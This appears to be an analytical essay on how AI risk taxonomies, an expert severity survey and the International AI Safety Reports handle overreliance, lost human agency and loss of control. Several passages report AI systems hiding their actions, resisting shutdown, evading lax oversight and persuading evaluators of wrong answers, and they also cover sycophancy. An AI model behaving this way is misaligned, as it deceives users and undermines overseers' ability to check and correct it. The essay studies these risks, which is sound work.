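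Reversal does come up under 6.1, where Slattery and colleagues warn that a totalitarian regime could be extremely difficult to dismantle once it uses AI to maintain control. In that case, most people have lost their agency to other people, who retain their own. This harm differs from enfeeblement and calls for different remedies, such as limits on monopoly rather than practice at doing tasks without AI.

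Subdomain 6.3 concerns the value of human work. It could cover the case that DeepMind's 2023 definition missed, where a skill dies out because employers stop hiring trainees. But the description of 6.3 focuses on artists, writers and programmers, and someone classifying risks might equally put the loss of trainee jobs under 6.2, which covers inequality and job quality.

Subdomain 5.2 roughly covers passive loss of control, and 7.1 covers active loss of control, where AI systems act in conflict with human goals. A ministry whose staff no longer check an obedient system would therefore fit 5.2. The paper on catastrophic risks from the December batch, by Chin (2025), analyses six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control. It has entries under both subdomains, most likely because sudden loss of control was classified under 7.1 and gradual loss under 5.2.

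Related concerns also appear outside domain 5. Under misinformation, subdomain 3.2 includes overreliance on personalised news, which could split a society into groups with different ideas of what is true. Under malicious use, the description of cheating includes possible harm to the intellectual development of students who regularly rely on AI. Counting only the entries in domain 5 would miss these concerns, along with any that coders had assigned to 6.1, 6.3 or 7.1. Counting everything in 5.2 as enfeeblement would overcount it, because 5.2 also includes concerns about people who let an AI system choose their career.

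### What the causal coding records

The causal scheme gives the two subdomains different profiles.

| | 5.1 | 5.2 | All risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by humans | 45% | 26% | 38% |
| Caused by AI | 23% | 24% | 42% |
| Other or unclear cause | 32% | 50% | 20% |
| Intentional | 12% | 13% | 35% |
| Unintentional | 58% | 39% | 35% |
| Other or unclear intent | 30% | 48% | 30% |
| Before deployment | 0% | 0% | 13% |
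| After deployment | 88% | 67% | 62% |
| Other or unclear timing | 12% | 33% | 25% |

The typical entry on overreliance (5.1) describes an unintended result of something a person did, and 38% of the entries fit this description. Entries on lost agency (5.2) have no such typical pattern, and in 35% of them the coders could assign neither a definite cause nor a definite intent.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that risks with such mixed coding are either more contested in the literature or more complex than others. There may be a simpler reason. Yampolskiy's paper was about how an AI system becomes dangerous, so it made sense to ask who caused the danger and whether they meant to. Those questions may be harder to answer when thousands of offices each hand over a little work for sensible reasons, because nobody in particular has caused the result.

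The percentages describe how authors wrote about a risk, which limits their use to regulators. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks that authors attribute to humans through training requirements, and risks they attribute to AI through technical standards. This approach could fail for overreliance. Nearly half of the entries under 5.1 list humans as the cause, so regulators would require training, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that training cannot prevent automation bias.

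The zeros for the period before deployment also need careful reading. They make sense as a record of when the harm happens, since people can't rely too much on a system before anyone uses it. But developers choose the interface, tone and instructions before release, and these affect how far people trust the system. Slattery and colleagues recommend the pre-deployment entries to organisations concerned with safety during development, and a company that read only those entries would find nothing about overreliance.

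### Why frequent mention does not mean severe harm

Slattery and colleagues don't treat the share of documents that mention a risk as a measure of its seriousness. Unfair discrimination (63%) and cyberattacks and weapons (60%) appear in nearly twice as many documents as lost agency (34%), while risks from AI systems interacting with one another appear in only 7%. Slattery and colleagues treat that low figure as a possible gap that future lists should fill.

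The documents are not independent of one another. Of the 24 with entries under 5.1, three are DeepMind lists by Weidinger and colleagues, and a fourth is a study by Li and colleagues that draws partly on DeepMind's list. Later authors often start from earlier lists, as the MIT researchers did, so a category can spread because it was in an influential paper.

Counting entries instead of documents creates a different distortion, because one long, detailed report can count as much as twenty short ones. Risks from interacting AI systems and lost agency each make up 3% of the database, but the entries on interacting systems come from five documents and those on lost agency come from 25.

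An entry does not need evidence behind it. The AI Risk Repository defines an AI risk as the possibility of "an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI, with no minimum likelihood or damage. A chatbot giving a user bad advice and a society losing the ability to govern itself therefore each count as one entry.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also runs an AI Incident Tracker, which sorts reported events by the same risk domains and by cause, severity and the people affected. Its guidance is to keep reported incidents separate from predicted risks and to consult a third resource, a survey of experts, on which risks matter most. Incident totals would probably understate harm in both subdomains, and more so in 5.2 than in 5.1, because, as Li and colleagues noted, slow harms seldom show up as incidents.

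Slattery and colleagues say that one limitation of their work is that it does not cover the likelihood or severity of risks, and they call for researchers to assess both. The expert survey has since provided figures for severity.

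## How severe 272 experts judged the two MIT categories

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries to judge the harm that each of the repository's 24 subdomains could cause by 2030. Slattery and many of the specialists are among the paper's authors.

Overreliance and unsafe use (5.1 in the repository) ranked 20th of 24 by severity, but 8th when all the experts picked the risks that concerned them most. Loss of human agency and autonomy (5.2) was outside the top five on both lists.

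### How the survey worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, which collects anonymous judgements in rounds. After each round, experts see how the others answered and why, and can change their own answers. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to a well-known participant. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or signed up through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried about it than experts in general.

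Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. Among them, 111 claimed expertise in overreliance and 127 in loss of agency. These samples are larger than most. Only 34 experts, for example, claimed expertise in environmental harm.

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked the experts how likely each risk was to cause each level of harm between 2025 and 2030. For each of two scenarios, every expert spread 100 points over five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

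The researchers kept the second scenario vague because they feared that a figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. One expert on overreliance objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that the nuclear industry does not cut costs on safety and that AI needs a similar approach.

### From five levels to one number

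To rank the risks, the researchers turned each set of 100 points into a mean:

mean severity = 1 × p(negligible) + 2 × p(minor) + 3 × p(substantial) + 4 × p(severe) + 5 × p(catastrophic)

In a made-up example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert puts 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic, which gives a mean of 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

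This number includes likelihood, so it doesn't measure severity alone. An expert might think enfeeblement would be the worst thing that could happen to humanity but give it a 2% chance by 2030. That 2% adds only 0.1 to the mean, and the other 98% determines the rest. A low rank therefore means that experts expect less harm by 2030, though they may still think the worst case would be terrible.

The mean also treats every step on the scale as equal. For physical harm, "substantial" covers 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" goes up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" starts above that. Moving ten points from severe to catastrophic raises the mean by 0.1, even if the expert has in mind a thousand deaths for severe and ten million for catastrophic.

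Very different opinions can also have nearly the same mean. Someone who puts 61 points on negligible and 39 on catastrophic gets a mean of 2.56, almost the same as in the example above. For overreliance, one person might expect a steady run of moderate mistakes, while another expects either little harm or disaster.

### Results for overreliance and lost agency

Saeri and colleagues tabulate exact figures only for the five most severe risks, but their other results put limits on the two reliance categories.

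| | Overreliance (5.1) | Lost agency (5.2) | Dangerous capabilities (7.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts claiming expertise | 111 | 127 | 120 |
| Rank by mean severity | 20th | Below 5th | Joint 1st |
| Mean severity, business as usual | At most 3.44 | At most 3.44 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Between 5% and about 18% | Between 5% and about 18% | 21.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | 5% to 10% | 5% to 10% | 12% |
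| Rank among top concerns | 8th | Below 5th | Joint 4th |

The fifth most severe risk has a mean of 3.44, so neither reliance category can exceed that. Pragmatic mitigations lowered every mean by between 0.36 and 0.53, so neither can exceed 3.08 with them. Even with mitigations, the experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, but only five risks stayed above 10%, and neither reliance category was among them. The upper limit of 18% without mitigations assumes that mitigations reduced the chance of catastrophe for these two categories by no more than eight percentage points, since Saeri and colleagues report that the largest reductions were between eight and ten.

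Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Overreliance ranked 20th by mean severity, but that doesn't settle whether it is one of the 18, because the two measures rank risks differently. Competitive dynamics, the race between companies or states to develop AI, is tied for the highest mean (3.49) but has a lower chance of catastrophe (16.6%) than power centralization (18.0%), which has a slightly lower mean. MIT FutureTech's interactive chart, *AI Priority Risk View*, sorts risks by chance of catastrophe by default.

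Ranks also make small differences look large. The top five means span only 0.05, which is how much a mean would fall if five percentage points moved from catastrophic to severe. Saeri and colleagues report that the scores cluster around "substantial", which is 3 on the scale, so the 20th risk may not be far below the first.

The panel saw potential harm in overreliance, rating health care's vulnerability to it at a median of 4 out of 5. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* attributes this rating to the immediate harm to people when medical AI fails. That explanation is more about accepting wrong outputs than about doctors slowly losing skill.

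### A scale with no column for lost judgement

Experts chose a level of harm from a table with ten columns. Five cover deaths and injuries, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five cover harmful content, unequal treatment, privacy, democracy and people's rights. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level among them. Four columns are most relevant to reliance.

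| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Moderately offensive content at most | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Hate speech or harmful misinformation affecting thousands | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Harassment or incitement affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression |
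| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass radicalisation, social unrest | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Breakdown of truth and trust | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

None of the ten columns covers the loss of a skill or of the ability to think for oneself. The paper says the scale's descriptions include effects on wellbeing, but no column covers those either. The closest entry is at the top of the toxic content column, where one example of catastrophe is that people can no longer discern facts.

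Experts therefore had to convert lost skill into a harm that the scale covered. Suppose doctors across a country get worse at finding tumours without AI, and the AI then fails for a month. An expert could estimate the deaths from missed cancers and choose "substantial" or "severe". But if the AI never fails, the lost skill causes no deaths and has no place on the scale. Loss of critical thinking is even harder to convert, because its harms are spread over thousands of decisions that nobody would trace back to it.

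Saeri and colleagues recognised a similar problem with AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could be harmed. No column covered that, so they told experts to adapt the one on human rights. Many found this difficult, and the researchers warn readers not to take the resulting low ratings as a sign that the risk is unimportant. They give no such specific warning about overreliance. The cases differ because overreliance can also kill people or cost money, and experts could rate those effects directly. The problem therefore applies only to the loss of ability itself.

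The scale also mostly leaves out whether damage can be undone. The environmental column runs from reversible to irreversible damage, and the column on democratic norms mentions lock-in, but the others measure only the size of the harm. This matters for enfeeblement, which is serious in large part because it could be hard to undo.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that equal levels in different columns may not be equally bad, and that money may have been the easiest to quantify. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which equates one death with $100,000, so a harm that people already measure in dollars can reach the top level fairly easily. One expert wrote that AI-assisted financial scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would come to $100 billion over five years, but nobody keeps a similar total for overreliance.

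The researchers also warn that experts may find it easier to picture the severity levels for security threats than for gradual social change. Overreliance could reach the catastrophic level through small mistakes alone, since ten million errors costing $10,000 each would be enough. That is two million errors a year worldwide for five years, and an expert thinking about a single user might not add them up.

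### What the experts wrote

The researchers published five written comments on each of the two categories, chosen to be representative, distinct, concrete and clear. The comments come from different parts of the survey, and each reflects the purpose of the question it answers.

Experts' comments on the severity of overreliance tend to start from past events. One expert thought negligible or minor harm unlikely because lawyers had filed briefs citing cases that an AI had made up, a mistake that could cost $10,000 each time. Minor harm begins at $10,000, so one such filing rules out "negligible" but not "minor". A hundred would cost $1 million, which counts as "substantial".

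A comment about who is vulnerable is closer to the older research on automation. The commenter argued that generative AI is so nearly accurate that people gradually stop being suspicious and trust it with everything, even though it can still make very large mistakes. Skitka's students did not have time to lose their suspicion in this way, so this would be an additional cause of overreliance.

The most worried comment on overreliance came from an expert explaining their top three concerns. The expert chose risks that were harder to prevent and might be irreversible over very likely risks, such as privacy breaches, that rules or technical fixes would probably reduce soon. They included overreliance because they thought it develops silently, reinforces itself, and is "extremely difficult to reverse once institutionalized". They described societies that hand decisions to AI and lose critical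 judgement, which fits the repository's definition of 5.2 better than 5.1.

The reverse happened too. One expert commenting on lost agency gave a 10% chance of severe harm, mainly because people who use AI as a daily companion or therapist may come to depend on it, which has already been linked to suicide. That kind of dependence clearly belongs in 5.1. If specialists in both fields confuse the categories like this, a small difference between their ratings probably means little.

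For lost agency, another expert put 10 points on catastrophic harm in business as usual and 5 with pragmatic mitigations, citing "gradual disempowerment" and the risk that one set of values becomes permanently fixed. Kulveit and colleagues made the argument for gradual disempowerment in 2025. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, ordinary people have some power because economies, states and cultures need their work, thinking and consent. As AI replaces human work, thinking and consent, strikes, consumer choices and votes may lose their force without anyone planning it.

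By this argument, losing agency could lead to catastrophe even if machines make no mistakes. But the expert also wrote that cheap controls seldom address such failures, so it is odd to halve the probability when those controls are in place. Perhaps the expert expected a few of them to work, or was more comfortable with round numbers. An expert on overreliance raised the second possibility after noticing a shift of about five percentage points between the scenarios, and wondered how much of it was cognitive bias.

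The experts also disagreed in their comments about who should act. The expert who wrote about gradual disempowerment held users primarily responsible and wanted them to learn to delegate more carefully. Another raised the responsibility of companies that build general-purpose AI to the highest level, because their design choices come before anyone else's. On overreliance, a third blamed the organisations that deploy AI, which have incentives to ignore even effective safeguards. Across nearly all 24 risks, the panel put most responsibility on general-purpose developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. That seems right for chatbot design, but employers control the workload and training that Laux and Ruschemeier link to automation bias.

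### Why overreliance ranks 8th on one list and 20th on the other

Saeri and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind easily, and experts may care about things the severity scale does not fully capture.

The first reason is plausible because only people who claimed expertise in overreliance rated its severity, whereas the whole panel chose top concerns. Many people who use chatbots at work have probably seen colleagues trust them too much, and may worry about it without having studied the damage. The data are public, so it should be possible to check this. If it is the main cause, most people who picked overreliance as a top concern should have claimed no expertise in it.

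The comments support the second reason to some extent. Experts justified their severity ratings by citing legal costs and suicides, which the scale can measure, but explained their top concerns in terms of lost judgement and changes that would be hard to reverse, which it mostly can't. These comments are weak evidence, though, because there are only ten and the researchers selected them. The missing column also doesn't explain why disinformation came third among top concerns but was outside the top five by severity, since the scale has entries on propaganda, elections and the breakdown of trust that fit it well.

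Both questions asked about harm between 2025 and 2030, so the short horizon should not explain the gap. But experts seem to have applied that limit less strictly when choosing concerns. One picked lost agency because the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might come within those five years, even if the harm came later. This expert imagined society depending so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that people could no longer switch them off to find out what was wrong. Someone with that view could reasonably give lost agency a low severity score for 2030 and still call it a top concern.

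The two lists also count opinions differently, which Saeri and colleagues don't discuss. The severity ranking averages all the raters, including those who think the harm is small. For the list of top concerns, each expert could pick three, and even the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen by only 26.8%. At most 21.6% chose overreliance, since that was the share of the fifth-placed risk. It could therefore rank 8th because a minority worried about it a great deal, while nearly four-fifths of the panel left it out.

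Finally, the harm may really be milder. The low scores came from people who claimed to know the subject. The repository's definition of 5.1 is mainly about individual users, and much of the damage it covers is mistakes that someone can catch or compensate for. The one direct measurement of skill loss, the clinicians' 6% drop, is worrying but far from catastrophic.

I think this last explanation is probably right for overreliance as the repository defines it, over five years. But the experts who ranked it high weren't necessarily wrong, since many seem to have been worried about what reliance could lead to after 2030. The survey didn't score those later effects, so overreliance's 20th-place ranking is weak evidence about enfeeblement.

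### Doubts about the probabilities

The panel's probabilities for catastrophe are high. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. They also stress that the panelists are specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters. In research on long-range forecasting, specialists have often given much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but under a much stricter definition (800 million deaths in one case, compared with one million here).

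Saeri and colleagues report that the panel's estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. This is a loose standard, since it would allow a true figure of 1% where the panel estimated 10%.

Readers also cannot add the figures up. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, warns against combining the figures because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. The overlap matters particularly for overreliance and lost agency because experts described some of the same events under both.

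Vasco Grilo raised a different objection in a June 2026 comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post about the study. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI may not have increased the risks, and may only have become associated with them because people are building it into everything.

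One panellist had raised much the same question during the survey about AI that works worse for some groups than for others, asking whether the harm was an absolute amount or the difference from a world without AI. The survey question doesn't specify which. The paper comes closest to an answer in a caveat that the probabilities summarise the panel's beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The caveat is fair, but it doesn't answer Grilo's question.

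His objection seems strongest for harms such as fraud, which were common before AI. Dependence on chatbots is new, but some of the harm would have happened anyway. A lonely person who trusts a chatbot's bad medical advice might otherwise have trusted a website, or seen a doctor. In Skitka's experiment, half the students flew without the monitoring aid, so the extra events missed by the other half could be attributed to it. The experts had no comparison group, so they had to guess both what reliance on AI would do by 2030 and what people would have done without AI.

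## The International AI Safety Report: human autonomy and loss of control

The International AI Safety Report reviews research and describes in words how strong the evidence is and how bad the outcome could be, rather than scoring risks as the MIT survey did. Governments started the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), was the work of 96 experts. Bengio and colleagues published the second in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Both editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, and neither recommends policies.

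The 2025 edition treated overreliance mainly as a way for people to lose control of AI systems. The 2026 edition moved most of this discussion to a new section on human autonomy, which clarified the harms to individuals but made the harm to whole societies easier to miss.

### Three classes of risk

Both editions sort risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use covers deliberate harm done with AI, such as scams or cyberattacks. Malfunctions cover harm that nobody intended, such as false medical advice. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society and the economy, so they can arise even if every system works as its maker intended.

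The report's classes of malfunction and systemic risk separate cases that other lists group together as overreliance. A doctor who accepts a wrong reading from an AI system is affected by a malfunction. If the readings are right but the doctor slowly loses the skill to work without them, the harm can only be classed as systemic, because the system worked correctly.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report listed six systemic risks: effects on jobs, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. Bengio and colleagues then narrowed the scope of the 2026 report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Only two systemic risks have a section in 2026: labour-market impacts and risks to human autonomy, which had no section of its own in 2025. Bengio and colleagues chose subjects where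 scientific understanding is thinnest and left others to bodies such as the UN's scientific panel, so the new section doesn't show that they considered the loss of autonomy more serious than environmental damage.

The 2025 report's list of risks included the danger that hospitals or banks relying on the same few AI systems would all fail at once. The 2026 edition treats this as a difficulty for risk management, in a different chapter from autonomy. But the two problems make each other worse, because a hospital can keep running when a system fails only if its staff can still work without it.

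### Passive loss of control in 2025

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This can happen passively, when people give control away, or actively, when systems undermine it, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down.

The International AI Safety Report describes two routes to passive loss of control. People may hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they may stop overseeing a system because they strongly trust its decisions and nobody requires them to check. Competition can also push companies or governments to delegate more than they would like.

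The International AI Safety Report bases these concerns partly on research into automation bias. That research better supports the claim that people could lose control by trusting AI too much than the claim that they could lose it because AI is too opaque to check. The students in Skitka's study had reliable gauges they could have checked, but staff at a benefits office whose software weighs thousands of factors in a second have nothing equivalent. Reminding them to check would achieve little.

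The two routes also differ in how much control people lose. The 2025 edition defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it. Staff who have stopped checking a system because they trust it still have that ability and could start checking again. They would lose it only if they also lost something else, such as the skill to judge the system's decisions, the colleagues who used to judge them, or any way to switch the system off without stopping the office's work. So misplaced trust alone isn't a loss of control in this sense. It becomes a loss that people can't easily reverse only when combined with deskilling or staff cuts.

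Passive loss of control also fits poorly under malfunctions, because the software may do exactly what its maker promised while the failure lies in how an organisation uses it. The International AI Safety Report covers the idea in one paragraph and a branch of a diagram, then devotes the rest of the section to active scenarios, which researchers discuss more. It lists passive scenarios among the evidence gaps because they have received "particularly limited study".

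The 2025 edition raises related concerns in other sections. Under reliability, Bengio notes that users often don't know a product's limits, partly because of misleading advertising. The section on jobs covers the autonomy of workers whose employers use AI to assign tasks and monitor performance, which often harms the workers' wellbeing. These workers may not rely on the system at all. In a chapter on safeguards, Bengio returns to automation bias and warns that people who supervise automated decisions tend to trust the system more than they should. This bias weakens human supervision as a protection against many other risks, including errors unrelated to loss of control.

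### From a paragraph to a footnote

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues kept loss of control among the malfunctions but limited the section to active scenarios. They mention passive loss of control only in a footnote, as the case where human control weakens because AI is widespread and people rely heavily on it for decisions and other work that society depends on. They add there that the autonomy section partly discusses similar scenarios, but that section doesn't refer back or use the term "passive loss of control".

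| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passive loss of control | A paragraph and part of a diagram, under malfunctions | A footnote, under malfunctions |
| Human autonomy | No section of its own; worker autonomy comes under jobs | Its own section, under systemic risks |
| Automation bias | A basis for passive loss of control, and a weakness of human supervision | A heading within the autonomy section |
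| Reliance on a few systems | A systemic risk | A challenge for risk management |

The meaning of "passive loss of control" changed along with its place in the report. Under the 2025 description, a single ministry could passively lose control if it stopped checking one system. The 2026 footnote refers to broad adoption, so one ministry doing this may no longer count.

According to the 2026 report, active loss of control requires a system with the capabilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. An obedient system in a ministry that pays it little attention meets only the third condition. The report divides that condition into how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the system has access to, and what it has permission to do. Staff who trust a system will presumably use it in more critical infrastructure and give it more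 access and permissions.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report argues that a system needs greater capabilities to undermine human control when oversight is better. If so, it should need less capability as oversight decays. A system that could not deceive an alert supervisor might get past one who had stopped reading its logs. Passive loss of control would then be dangerous in itself and would also make active loss of control easier.

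The International AI Safety Report draws one link between human autonomy and loss of control. It suggests that people who form strong emotional attachments to AI systems may try to remove restrictions on those systems for ethical reasons, and it cites its autonomy section for evidence of such attachments.

There is a good argument for treating human autonomy and loss of control separately. Preventing an AI system from deceiving its overseers is largely a technical problem, while keeping a ministry's staff attentive depends on workload, training and management. The evidence also differs, since evidence on loss of control comes from testing models and evidence on autonomy comes from observing people.

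The drawback is that the 2026 report no longer connects passive loss of control to catastrophe. In 2025 Bengio wrote that researchers had sketched the paths from active or passive loss of control to catastrophic outcomes only "in broad strokes", a weak claim that covered both kinds. The 2026 report still discusses extreme outcomes for active loss of control, but its autonomy section has nothing comparable.

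*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no common, clear definition of loss of control, either in work on AI or in other safety-critical industries. It also notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI classes loss of control as a systemic risk, a term the EU defines in law. The same event can therefore be classed as a malfunction in one document and a systemic risk in another.

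*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that applies methods from safety engineering, keeps the distinction between active and passive loss of control and adds one between losing control in an instant and losing it over years. Passive loss can be sudden, for example if an agency stops checking its software right after a budget cut. The paper also reports the view that loss of control is a harm in itself, alongside lost lives and lost money. On that view, a ministry that no longer supervises its software has already been harmed, even if the software never makes a mistake. The MIT survey had no column where experts could record such a harm.

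### Lost skill: the colonoscopy study and a survey

Bengio and colleagues begin with thinking skills because autonomy depends on competence. Their main evidence is a study in which clinicians found fewer tumours without AI after some months of working with it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on a law blog, says the study was of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

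Bengio and colleagues put the drop at "approximately 6%" and leave open whether they mean a relative fall or a fall of six percentage points. The difference is large. Suppose that clinicians found a tumour in 30 of every 100 patients before the AI arrived:

relative fall of 6%: 30 × 0.94 = 28.2 patients in every 100

fall of six percentage points: 30 − 6 = 24 patients in every 100

Suppose a hospital examines 10,000 people a year without AI and initially finds tumours in 30% of them. A 6% relative fall in the detection rate would mean 180 more patients with missed tumours, while a fall of 6 percentage points would mean 600. The gap would be wider if the starting rate were lower. The 6% figure can't show whether deskilling is mild or severe until it is clear which kind of fall it describes.

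Even a large drop would not by itself show that the AI caused it. Bengio and colleagues mention no comparison group of clinicians who never had the AI. Without one, the drop could partly reflect busier clinics or a change in which patients were examined without AI. The report calls for further studies to support the findings on AI and thinking skills, and does not mention a replication of this study.

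The loss also has to be weighed against the benefit of the AI while it is in use. If a doctor becomes slightly worse without the AI but much better with it, patients may be safer overall as long as the AI is available. The study measured how much worse doctors perform when they lose the AI, which is only part of what a hospital needs to know.

In the other study of thinking skills, which had 666 participants, those who used AI tools more heavily scored lower on a critical thinking questionnaire. Cognitive offloading mediated the association, meaning that heavier users handed over more mental work and people who handed over more scored lower. This is weaker evidence than the colonoscopy study, partly because the participants rated themselves, and Skitka's students showed how badly people can judge their own dealings with a machine. Causation could also run the other way, since people who dislike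 hard thinking may be quicker to pass it to a chatbot.

Neither study involved children, who may never develop skills that adults already have and could lose. Bengio and colleagues say that children's early use of AI may shape how their skills and habits develop. Oxford CCAI objects in *A reflection of 2026 International AI Safety Report and Children* (2026) that the edition makes autonomy a central concern but leaves large gaps in the evidence about children. This is a strong objection, because a study that compares people's skills before and after AI is introduced can't detect that someone failed to develop a skill in the first place.

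### Accepting wrong outputs

For automation bias, Bengio and colleagues rely mostly on a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. People were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI.

The finding about effort is better supported than the one about attitudes. Researchers can assign extra effort to people at random, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that effort matters. They can't assign attitudes at random, and people who like AI may differ from others in other ways, such as how carefully they do online tasks. Bengio and colleagues give the direction of both effects but not their size, so we can't compare the results with the 65% of wrong recommendations that Skitka's students followed. Labelling data is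 also very different from reading a scan, where a mistake would matter more to the person making it.

The finding about effort implies that a design encourages errors if users can accept a suggestion with one click but need six to change it. Bengio and colleagues mention making people think slowly before they decide as a remedy. Adding a pause before users accept a suggestion may help, but adding the same pause before they correct one would probably make matters worse.

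Another study found that when people used a chatbot to help them write, both their text and their own opinions shifted towards the views the chatbot suggested. Counting accepted errors would not detect this effect, because an opinion about a policy isn't wrong in the way that a missed tumour is. The effect relates to what Bengio and colleagues call authenticity, having values and motives that are one's own, which a person could partly lose without losing any skills.

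Outside the autonomy section, both editions describe how developers can make a system easier to trust without making it more reliable. In one experiment described in the 2026 edition, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right but no better at giving right answers. The 2025 edition reports a similar result with evaluators who worked under time pressure. The AI's summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and some contained invented quotations that the evaluators believed were real.

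Bengio and colleagues also describe language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. DeepMind's 2021 list treated human-like design as a reason for people to trust a system too much. If the finding about warm models holds more widely, warmth raises trust while lowering accuracy, and standard tests would miss the drop in accuracy.

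The International AI Safety Report takes some of its remedies for overreliance from fields outside AI, where researchers have proposed holding people more accountable for their decisions and varying their tasks to keep them engaged. For AI in particular, it mentions "reliance drills", which organisations can use to monitor their staff for overreliance, and teaching "AI literacy", the ability to use AI tools to one's benefit. It warns that how well these measures work depends on the task, the users and the setting. Rules that make people do a task without AI also take away the benefit for which people adopted it.

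### AI companions and emotional dependence

The largest change Bengio and colleagues report between the two editions is the growth of AI companions, chatbots that engage users emotionally, often as a friend or partner. Some now have tens of millions of users. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing to use them were enjoyment and curiosity, ahead of companionship.

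The evidence on how chatbots affect their users is mixed. Some researchers associate heavy use with more loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and one team found no measurable effect on dependence or social health. Bengio and colleagues believe the effect depends on the user, the chatbot and the amount of use, in which case these results could all be true. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because people with existing vulnerabilities tend to use AI more, so heavy users may have been lonelier to begin with.

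OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT, which isn't sold as a companion, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week, and about 0.07% show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues convert the second figure to roughly 490,000 people, which implies about 700 million weekly users and puts the first figure at slightly more than a million people. These are OpenAI's estimates about its own product, and they count people in difficulty who use ChatGPT, not people it harmed. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition, though some researchers think they may amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable.

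Their threshold for emotional dependence is high, involving intense craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and thinking marked by self-deception and persistent bad feeling. Someone who chats with an AI companion every evening and enjoys it would not meet that threshold. DeepMind's 2023 definition of overreliance has no such threshold and might well include that person.

Specialist chatbots have also helped people manage depression, with small to moderate improvements. Supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building people's confidence, but researchers disagree about whether exchanges with an AI companion count as a relationship, so it is hard to say whether companions could have this benefit.

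The last harms covered in the autonomy section concern information. Chatbots can introduce subtle errors into what people read, and many are sycophantic, meaning that they tell users things that fit their stated views. Bengio and colleagues also include information about people, because institutions use it to make decisions that affect their lives. The section therefore covers people who never used the system, such as a loan applicant whom a bank's software turns down.

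### Seriousness without a score

In place of numbers, Bengio and colleagues use a vocabulary of evidence and uncertainty. They apply it quite differently to the two subjects.

| | Loss of control | Risks to human autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Early signs of relevant capabilities, mostly in laboratory tests | Some measured effects on people, mostly over short periods |
| Likelihood | Expert opinion "varies greatly" | No estimate and no range of expert opinion |
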